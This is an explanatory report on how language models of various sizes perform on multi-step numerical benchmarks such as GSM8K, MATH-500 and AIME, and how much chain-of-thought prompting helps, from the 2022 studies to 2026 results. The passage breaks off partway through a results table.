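# Testing language models of different sizes on multi-step numerical problems with chain-of-thought prompting, and what the results say about reliability

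## What is tested when a language model solves a multi-step numerical problem?

A multi-step numerical problem takes several calculations to answer, with later calculations using the results of earlier ones. An example is adding a tip to a restaurant bill and then splitting the total. Researchers give large collections of such problems to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to measure how well the models calculate and how much better large models do than small ones. The problems suit this purpose because a computer can mark the answers and because a mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong.

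### How a language model arrives at a number

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Computing the probabilities takes a very long series of multiplications and additions with stored numbers, called parameters, whose values were set in training. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175B.

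The prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. Prompting affects what the model writes without changing its parameters, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples.

Test results depend partly on how the model picks each token. Suppose that after "15 + 6 =" a model gives "21" a probability of 80% and "22" a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the model writes 21 every time. Sampling sharpens or flattens the probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T, then draws a token at random according to the adjusted probabilities. The adjustment replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the model writes 22 one time in five, and at T = 0.5 about one time in seventeen. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which is why testers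 often call greedy decoding "temperature 0". Greedy decoding makes answers repeatable but not necessarily correct, since a model that gave "22" a probability of 80% would write 22 every time.

### A worked problem

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a typical school-level problem. A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 bulldogs. Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each bulldog eats 3 kilograms. How much food does the kennel need for a week?

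1. The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day.
2. The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day.
3. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day.
4. In a week they eat 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms.

The correct answer is 147. A model can miss it by leaving out a step. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on similar problems wrote 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21, added them and answered 56. Its arithmetic was right, but it never multiplied by the number of dogs, so 56 is only enough for one dog of each breed.

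The other way to fail is to plan the steps correctly but get a calculation wrong, for example by writing 21 × 7 = 141. The same fine-tuned model made a similar error on another item, in which Jeff and Brad share 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. It wrote the correct equation, 5x = 100, but then put x at 25 instead of 20 and gave Jeff the whole 100 dollars. The model had a calculator that replaced its result wherever it wrote out a calculation in a special format. Here it had put only the number 25 in that format, without the division, so the calculator did not correct the error.

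Testers normally mark only the final number. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models from Stanford, counted an answer as right if it matched the stored one exactly. This method is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but it treats 141 the same as a wild guess. It also gives credit for faulty working that happens to end at the right number. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 correct answers from a Google model and found two such cases.

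### GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME

The kennel problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues released. They paid freelancers to write the problems and told them not to reuse a setting or template. Each solution takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. About 7,500 are for training and the other 1,319 for testing.

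The test was hard when it came out. The OpenAI team extrapolated from GPT-3 models of different sizes and estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10^16 parameters, some 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to solve 80% of the items. The team acknowledged that the extrapolation was naive, and it proved a poor guide to later progress. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed eleven models at 98% or more in spring 2026. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 led with 99.7%, or about four wrong answers in 1,319. Some of the items are faulty, so differences of a fraction of a point between the top scores mean little.

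MATH-500 is harder. Its 500 problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions. According to LLM Stats' *MATH*, the collection covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One problem is to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, the results page of a company that tests models, shows an incorrect attempt at it. The model correctly rewrites the sum as 3 plus three further terms and works these out as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. It then adds the three terms incorrectly, getting 8 instead of 9, so its final answer is 11 instead of 12.

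Answers in MATH-500 can be fractions or formulas as well as whole numbers, so the marking program has to recognise the same answer in different forms. Vals AI asks models to put the answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command that the program can find, and compares the contents with the stored answer. The best score there in January 2026 was 96.4%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have bunched at the top. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.4% on its *MATH-500 Benchmark* page, using the model's "high" setting, while Vals AI lists it at 96.0%, although the test and model are nominally the same. This 3.4-point difference is as large as the gap between first and seventeenth place in the Vals AI table, so comparing scores from different testers is unwise.

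The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour, 15-question contest for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. There are two papers a year, with 30 questions in total. According to Vals AI's *AIME*, the median contestant has historically solved four to six of the 15 questions in a paper. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is easy and blind guessing rarely works. The new papers each year also give testers fresh questions.

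AIME has too few questions to be a precise test. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the same model can score differently on two attempts because testers now mostly sample at a temperature above zero (some current models allow nothing else). Testers therefore repeat the whole exam and average the scores. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 exams, and *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) averages 16 answers to each question. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Vals AI table with 98.13%. For the 2026 exams, the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists 99.2% for Z.ai's own GLM-5.2, 98.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

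The strongest models are now tested on other problems. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, include none of these three tests, but they do include the hardest tier of FrontierMath, on which Astra scores 97.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page describes that tier as research-level mathematics, where a typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days. School and contest problems are still useful for comparing smaller or older models, and for checking whether a model that can do research mathematics also solves the kennel problem correctly every time.

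### Prompted working and reasoning models

A model can answer the kennel problem directly, with just "147", or it can write the four steps first. The steps that a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought. Writing them helps because once "15" and "6" are written, they become part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so it can add them directly. A model that answers directly has to get from the question to the answer without any written intermediate results. Cobbe and colleagues saw this effect in 2021, when a 6B model fine-tuned to write full solutions solved 20.6% of GSM8K and one fine-tuned to give only the answer solved 5.2%.

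Wei and colleagues then got large models to produce such working by prompting alone. They placed eight questions with worked solutions before the test question, and the model answered it in the same style. This is few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gives the model an instruction but no solved examples. Vals AI's AIME prompt is zero-shot and begins "Please reason step by step", while its MATH-500 prompt is few-shot because it includes one solved integral.

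A reasoning model is trained to write long working without being prompted to, often thousands of tokens in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts over. Epoch AI dates the first such models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary models to think step by step but left this request out for reasoning models, as OpenAI's guide to o1 advised.

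Many current products let the user choose either way of working. In Vals AI's AIME table, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.9% with its "thinking" mode off, using about 1,300 tokens per problem, and 95.4% with it on, using about 17,700. Both versions received the same prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between short prompted working and long trained working.

A published score may not show which of the two a tester measured. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), test code from the UK government, includes two sample results: OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano solved 23 of the 30 questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 Nano solved only 12. In Vals AI's tests on the 2024 and 2025 exams, the newer model scored 88.8% and the older one 81.2%. The likeliest cause of the reversal is the reasoning setting. The published command for the Inspect run does not specify how much reasoning to use, and GPT-5.4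 Nano probably wrote much less of it than it did for Vals AI. Harder questions in 2026 cannot explain the reversal, because the older model scored about the same in both places.

### Which model is the larger one?

Comparing accuracy across model sizes requires knowing the sizes, but hardly anyone outside the companies knows them for the best-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. The GPT-6 Astra announcement does not give one either. Sizes were already uncertain in 2022, when Wei and colleagues could write only that the GPT-3 versions they tested "presumably" had 350M to 175B parameters.

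Researchers can compare models of different sizes in two ways. One is to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in three sizes, and in Vals AI's MATH-500 table the 8B model scored 44.4%, the 70B model 65.0% and the 405B model 71.4%. The largest model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest and scored 27 points higher. The other way is to compare the price tiers of one product, where names such as "mini", "nano", "flash" and "lite" mark the cheaper and presumably smaller versions. In the same table, GPT-5 scored 96.0%, GPT-5 Mini 94.8% and GPT-5 Nano 93.8%, but OpenAI has not published how much smaller Nano is, so the difference in scores can't be matched to a difference in parameters.

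Even when a model's size is known, it can be ambiguous, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. GLM-5.2 has 744B parameters in total and 40B active ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so it could count as very large or medium depending on which number a study reports. Models of the same size can also perform differently. GLM-5.1, its predecessor, has exactly the same size but scored 95.3% on the 2026 AIME papers, four points lower than GLM-5.2. Newer training can even outweigh a large difference in size. Meta's 70B Llama 3.3 scored 73.4% on MATH-500, higher than the 405B model of the previous generation. Comparisons by size are most reliable within one family of models released together.

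### Accuracy and reliability

All the figures so far are accuracies, the share of answers that were right. Reliability is stricter. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a category of tasks if it can always, or nearly always, answer clear and unambiguous questions in that category correctly. Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is reliable, even when it is very high. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 98.13% on AIME amounts to nine wrong answers in 480, from 60 questions asked eight times each. The model could have failed one question in all eight runs and a second question once, while answering the other 58 correctly every time. Or it could have failed nine different questions once each. It would then be able to solve every question, but a user who asked a question only once could not know whether that answer was one of the wrong ones.

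## What did the first chain-of-thought tests find across model sizes?

In 2022, two groups of researchers tested chain-of-thought prompting on models from about 0.3B to 540B parameters. Both found that having a model write out its working at least doubled the accuracy of the largest models on GSM8K and did almost nothing for small ones. They concluded that the method only works on very large models, which was roughly right at the time but is wrong for current models.

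### Eight worked examples

One member of Wei and colleagues' team wrote the eight worked solutions for their few-shot prompts. In one, a server room has 9 computers and gets 5 more on each of 4 days, so the solution is 5 × 4 = 20, then 9 + 20 = 29. Every example ended with "The answer is" and a number, so the model, using greedy decoding, usually wrote some working and ended the same way.

To test direct answers, the researchers used the same eight questions but left out the working. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer, but after an example with working it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

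They tested five families of models: versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

| Model | Size | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
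| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | undisclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

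Model size improved accuracy much more when the models wrote out their working than when they answered directly. PaLM 540B, which has 67 times as many parameters as PaLM 8B, was only 13 points more accurate with direct answers but 53 points more accurate with written working.

PaLM 540B slightly beat the previous best result of 55%. Cobbe's team at OpenAI had reached that by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of problems and training a second model to judge its solutions, whereas PaLM needed only eight examples in the prompt.

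The models below 10B parameters scored slightly lower when they wrote out their working. Their scores could not fall far, because none of these models solved even 5% of the problems with or without it. PaLM 8B's score fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,319 problems. According to Wei and colleagues, the small models wrote fluent but illogical working and often gave no final answer that a program could read.

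### One-step problems

The gain disappeared on problems that take only one step. Wei and colleagues also tested models on subsets of MAWPS, another collection of word problems. On a subset of one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% both with and without chain-of-thought prompting, while GPT-3 175B fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with it. On MultiArith, a subset of problems that take several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 175B's from 33.8% to 91.7%.

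High starting scores only partly explain the small gains on one-step problems. A model that already scores 94% can't improve much, but LaMDA 137B scored 73.2% without chain-of-thought prompting and still gained only 3 points, compared with 37 on MultiArith. It seems more likely that the prompting helps by splitting a problem into steps that the model can already do one at a time. That would also explain why small models gained so little. PaLM 8B got fewer than half of the one-step problems right, so it will rarely get several steps right in a row.

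### Which part of the working helps?

A chain of thought makes the output longer, puts an equation on the page and may remind the model of things it learned in training. Any of these could be the cause of the gain. Wei and colleagues tried to separate them by changing the eight examples and rerunning the test on LaMDA 137B:

| What the examples contained | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
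| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 43.6 |

In one version of the test, the model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation for the problem before giving its answer. This tested whether the model just needs more computation, since a longer output allows more rounds of calculation before it gives a number. The model did no better than when it answered directly, so extra tokens alone were not enough, at least for a model with no training in using them.

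When the working came after the answer, the prompt contained the same solutions, but the model had to answer before writing any working of its own, and the gain disappeared again. This rules out the explanation that worked examples help only by making the model recall relevant knowledge.

Prompting for equations alone gave about half of the gain on MAWPS and none on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think that GSM8K questions are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one question, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. Prompted for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points, and gave the result as 6. The expression equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With full working, the model correctly wrote 4 × 1.25 = 5 and added 4 and 5.

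These comparisons are convincing within their limits, because shuffling the examples changed the GSM8K scores by only about 0.4 points. But LaMDA 137B solved just one GSM8K problem in seven even with full working, so it was a weak model for testing explanations.

### Who wrote the examples?

Two other members of the team wrote their own working for the same eight questions. With these versions, LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 14.3% for the original. It scored 11.1% with a terser version by the original writer, which shortened the server-room solution to little more than its two sums. With three sets of eight examples drawn at random from GSM8K's training problems, for which freelancers had written the solutions, it scored between 12.6% and 12.7%.

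Every version of the examples beat the direct answer's 6.5%, so the gain doesn't depend on one person's style, although its size does. The best and worst versions were 6.5 points apart, which is large compared with the 7.8-point gain from the original examples. Wei and colleagues ran the GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K with one set of examples in one order, so their scores could well have been a few points higher or lower with another writer. That variation is too small to explain a gain of 39 points, but it matters when comparing models with similar scores.

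Outside arithmetic, whether a model succeeded could depend on who wrote the examples in its prompt. When the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members could not write examples that worked, but a third wrote examples that led the model to solve the task perfectly.

### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with a single sentence. Their zero-shot method prompts the model twice:

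1. The first prompt gives the question and starts the answer with "Let's think step by step." The model carries on from there and writes its working.
2. The second prompt repeats the question and the working, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a program takes the first number in what it writes.

The researchers use the second prompt because a model with no examples to imitate may end its working in any format. To get a direct answer, they put "The answer (arabic numerals) is" right after the question.

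Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, the model in the GPT-3 175B row above. On GSM8K it solved 10.4% of the problems when asked directly, 40.7% with the zero-shot sentence and 48.7% with the eight worked examples from Wei and colleagues. The sentence alone therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that the eight examples gave. Two worked examples gave 41.3%, barely more than the sentence, and eight examples that showed answers without reasoning gave 15.6%. Wei and colleagues had measured 46.9% with the same model and eight worked examples, so the score differed by nearly two points even in a close repeat of the test.

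The wording of the added sentence mattered a lot. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% when asked directly, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step" and 57.5% with "Let's think". It scored only 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", so adding just any text wasn't enough. Worked examples could also give poor results if they didn't suit the test. With examples from a multiple-choice quiz on everyday knowledge, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, far below the 78.7% it scored with "Let's think step by step" and no examples.

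The two methods led to different mistakes. With the zero-shot sentence, the model sometimes reached the right answer and then kept calculating. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the Ferris wheel, and the question is how much the ride cost. The model correctly worked out 9 × 9 = 81, then subtracted this from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36. With worked examples, it rarely did this but made more arithmetic mistakes, typically when it put several operations on one line. For example, it calculated 5 × 6 + 5 × 6 as 90.

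Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models and found much the same pattern across sizes as with worked examples. On MultiArith, eight models between 0.3B and 13B scored between 1.3% and 3.2% when prompted for working, no better than with direct answers. On GSM8K, the same prompting raised PaLM 8B from 2.1% to 2.4%, PaLM 62B from 7.0% to 10.5% and PaLM 540B from 12.5% to 43.0%. The 62B model gained 20 points from worked examples but only 3.5 from a sentence asking for working, so it could evidently produce useful working but needed examples.

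### The 100B threshold

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy only in models of around 100B parameters, and that it hurts most models below 10B. They called it an emergent ability, meaning one that appears in large models and that nobody could have predicted from the scores of small ones. (Other researchers have since disputed whether such sudden jumps are real.)

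"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports results that only loosely fit a threshold of 100B parameters for the method to help. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K by 20 points, but it raised the score of LaMDA 137B, which has more than twice as many parameters, by only 8. The results in "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" are even harder to explain by size. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", the original GPT-3 175B scored 19.0% on MultiArith and text-davinci-002 scored 78.7%. The two models are presumably the same size, but text-davinci-002 had extra training. So there were already signs in 2022 that training mattered a great deal.

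Models of a few billion parameters now gain more from a chain of thought than PaLM 540B did. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open-weight models from 2024 on 800 GSM8K problems, and limited direct answers to 32 tokens to leave little room for working. With a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 23.1% to 91.1%, Llama 3.1 8B from 13.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen2.5 32B from 39.9% to 93.8%. The smaller Qwen model gained more than the larger one, 68 points against 54, because it scored much lower without a chain of thought and almost the same with one.

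Small reasoning models benefit too. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an 8B version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It scored 36.8% on GSM8K with direct answers and 77.4% with a chain of thought. The researchers also got it to 74.8% without asking it to show its steps, by altering values inside the model as it ran. Its average answer then grew from 66 tokens to 651, so it appears to have written out steps anyway.

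In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35B parameters. On GSM8K, the one-third of models with the largest gains from chain-of-thought prompting improved by about 69 points on average.

Much smaller models can now match the large models of 2022. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested 72 small models to challenge the 100B threshold. Qwen2.5 0.5B solved 46.8% of GSM8K, about the same as GPT-3 175B with eight worked examples, with 1/350 as many parameters. The 1.5B version scored 70.0% and the 3B version 84.7%. Some of this progress may come from training on problems like those in the test. But size isn't the main factor, since Mistral 7B scored 54.8% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.8%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute the difference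 mostly to Qwen's much larger training data and more elaborate fine-tuning.

They also found that asking these models to work step by step made little difference to their GSM8K scores. This is consistent with Kurtulush's large gains, because recent models tend to write out their working even when not asked. Asking for it therefore adds little unless the tester stops them from writing it out when a direct answer is wanted.

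A weaker version of the 2022 claim is that chain-of-thought prompting helps larger models more than smaller ones, even if it helps both. Ariel and colleagues checked this in eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series when the baseline was a direct answer they had simply asked for, but in only four when they cut that answer off after a few words. The result therefore depends partly on how the tester obtains the direct answer.

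### Do worked examples still beat a simple request?

In 2022, chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples scored higher on GSM8K than those without, by 8 points for text-davinci-002 and 14 for PaLM 540B. The advantage has since shrunk. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that, across a range of models and tasks, a chain of thought improved results by about the same amount with or without examples.

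Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* and argued that worked examples only show recent models what format to use. They tested models from 0.5B to 72B parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, and some also included worked examples.

When Cheng and colleagues changed the GSM8K scoring program to read the boxed answer, models scored higher when only asked to reason step by step than when also shown worked examples. The examples had seemed to help because the widely used version of the program took the last number in the output as the answer, which was not always the boxed number. Models shown examples copied a format the program could read, while models without them often lost marks for correct answers.

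They also tried fake examples under the old scoring. When they replaced the questions and solutions with "xxx" but kept the phrase "So the answer is", the examples still raised the score somewhat. When they replaced that phrase too, the benefit disappeared. This fits the idea that the models were copying the format rather than learning how to solve the problems. Kojima and colleagues had dealt with the same difficulty in 2022 by adding a second prompt to extract the answer.

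Worked examples still helped some weaker or older models after the correction, including Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the first Qwen 7B. Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without examples, so here too newer training mattered more than size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models were trained on so much written working that they no longer need examples of it. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

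A model can get the same score with both prompts but miss different problems. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with the request alone and 182 wrong with eight examples added, or about 14% either way. It missed only 91 problems with both prompts. It solved the rest, about half of each total, with the other prompt.

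## How much does chain-of-thought prompting add today, and to which models?

Studies disagree about which models gain most from chain-of-thought prompting. The 2022 tests found that it helped large models and did little for small ones. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to a summary by Ariel and colleagues, the report found that the method helps ordinary models, especially older or smaller ones, and adds a negligible amount to reasoning models.

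The Wharton team asked each question 25 times. Prompting non-reasoning models to think step by step made them slightly more accurate on average, but their answers also varied more, and they sometimes failed a question they would otherwise have got right. With the same prompt, reasoning models took much longer to answer and were hardly more accurate.

Models changed a lot between 2022 and 2025, which explains part of the conflict. The way researchers calculate the gain explains another part. They subtract a model's accuracy when asked for a direct answer from its accuracy when asked for a chain of thought, but many current models write out their working in both cases. The gain then looks small because both scores include the benefit of written working.

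### Mathematics gains most

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Zayne Sprague and colleagues studied which kinds of task chain-of-thought prompting helps with. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared it with direct answers, in a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised average accuracy from 56.1% to 56.8%.

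The team then ran its own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The gains on GSM8K and MATH were much larger. These are the results for five pairs of models, with the smaller or cheaper model of each pair first:

| Model | GSM8K, direct (%) | GSM8K, chain of thought (%) | GSM8K gain (points) | MATH gain (points) |
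|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5 | 85.4 | 66.9 | 33.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.0 | 85.6 | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 20.7 | 87.9 | 67.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 40.1 | 94.6 | 54.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 31.8 | 94.1 | 62.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 95.8 | 37.0 | 38.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22.9 | 89.4 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.2 | 96.1 | 33.9 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.6 | 91.4 | 52.8 | 23.2 |
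| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.4 | 92.7 | 40.3 | 22.7 |

Whether the smaller or larger model in a pair gained more from a chain of thought depended on the test. On GSM8K, the smaller model gained more in every pair. All ten models scored between 85% and 96% with a chain of thought, so the size of the gain depended mostly on how badly a model did without one. On the harder MATH problems, where scores had more room to rise, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained clearly more than their smaller counterparts, GPT-4o gained less, and the other two pairs were almost level.

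Sprague's team also asked which part of the work the written steps help with. They had models turn each GSM8K problem into a short computer program, then compared three ways of getting the answer from it. Models that answered straight from the program usually got only a minor part of the gain from written steps. They did much better when they worked through the program step by step, and results were usually best when a computer ran it. Written working thus seems to help mainly with carrying out the calculations and keeping track of the results, which an ordinary program does better.

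These models are now old, but gains were also larger on math in later tests. The three models that Kurtulush tested gained an average of about 61 points on both GSM8K and MATH, but only 3 on MMLU.

### What a prompt adds to a reasoning model

Reasoning models already write out their working at length, so asking them to think step by step should change little. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested this on ten multiple-choice datasets covering subjects from medicine to physics. Eight models that ran without a reasoning mode averaged 48.3% when asked for just the letter of the answer and 52.7% with the prompt "Let me think step by step." The averages for this prompt and four more elaborate ones were all within 0.8 points of each other. Four open-weight reasoning models averaged 70.8% without the step-by-step prompt and 70.7% with it.

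Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised its score more than any prompt did, but the gain varied between models. GPT-5.4 rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 68.1% to 70.2%. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added between 0.5 and 2.1 points. The models used at most a fifth of the larger limit, so they had little to gain from it.

Results on open-ended mathematics are similar for easy problems but not for hard ones. Ariel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with their reasoning modes on and off. With the mode off and a step-by-step prompt, Qwen3 14B scored 94.8% on the school problems in GSM8K and 87.8% on the competition problems in MATH-500. With the mode on, it scored 96.3% and 97.5%, so the longer reasoning helped mainly on the competition problems. Turning the mode on can also lower scores if the tester limits the length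 of answers. Qwen3.6 35B fell from 91.9% to 59.6% on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode on, and 38.5% of its answers reached the limit of 30,720 tokens.

The evidence on showing worked examples to reasoning models is mixed. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples consistently made its R1 model worse. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found the reverse for smaller models trained on R1's output. With five worked examples, the 14B and 32B models each reached their best accuracy on five of six datasets. On one dataset the 14B model reached 70.0%, a 367% increase over answering directly, which implies a direct score of about 15%. The direct prompt probably cut the model's reasoning short, since a reasoning model working normally would be unlikely to score so much lower. If so, the examples helped partly by restoring that reasoning.

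### Models write working when told not to

Switching off a reasoning mode does not stop a model from reasoning in its answer. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave six models questions of several kinds and had another model, GPT-5.5, check whether each reply contained a step of inference. With reasoning off, or at its lowest setting for one model, 99.7% of the replies to GSM8K and MATH problems contained one. When the prompt also demanded the final answer without any reasoning, 62.0% still contained one. The instruction lowered average accuracy by about 15 points.

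Whether a model writes out steps also depends on the form of the question. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in two other forms. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B wrote out steps for 37% of the questions when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was right, 87% when it had options to choose from, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. GSM8K and MATH-500 use the last form, on which models are least likely to answer without writing out steps.

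The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting is unreliable if the model also reasons step by step in some of the baseline answers, as a drug trial would be if part of the control group had taken the drug. According to Ariel and colleagues, most published comparisons are open to this problem. Of the 20 they examined that used direct answers as the baseline, only four constrained those answers in any way.

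### Two ways to get a direct answer

Ariel's team measured how much this matters by obtaining direct answers in two ways. For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only its final answer but did not restrict its output. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves, up to where the number should go, and limited the model to 16 more tokens. For the chain-of-thought condition, they added "Let's think step by step."

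One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. In the requested baseline, a 30B Qwen model correctly answered 3/2, using 84 tokens and explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. In the forced baseline, it incorrectly answered 10 × 3/2. With a chain of thought, it answered correctly in 218 tokens.

The main tests covered 29 open-weight models from five families. Each answered all of GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The team repeated every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which differed in wording and layout, and averaged the results. They then tested six larger models and Alibaba's commercial flagship, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off.

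When asked for the answer alone, the 29 models wrote more than 16 tokens on an average of 43% of GSM8K problems, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. The average was also 43% on MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A model that classified a sample of replies found a real step towards the answer in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Most of the other long replies only restated the question or added other text. At most 1% of the short replies contained a real step.

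The typical gain is still large by either measure. On GSM8K, the median model gained 50 points against the requested baseline and 59 against the forced one. On MATH-500 the figures were 31 and 44. Individual models differed much more, as the six larger ones show on GSM8K. The marking in this table accepts a correct answer in the wrong format:

| Model | Size (active) | Long replies (%) | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
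|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.9B | 0.5 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 94.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
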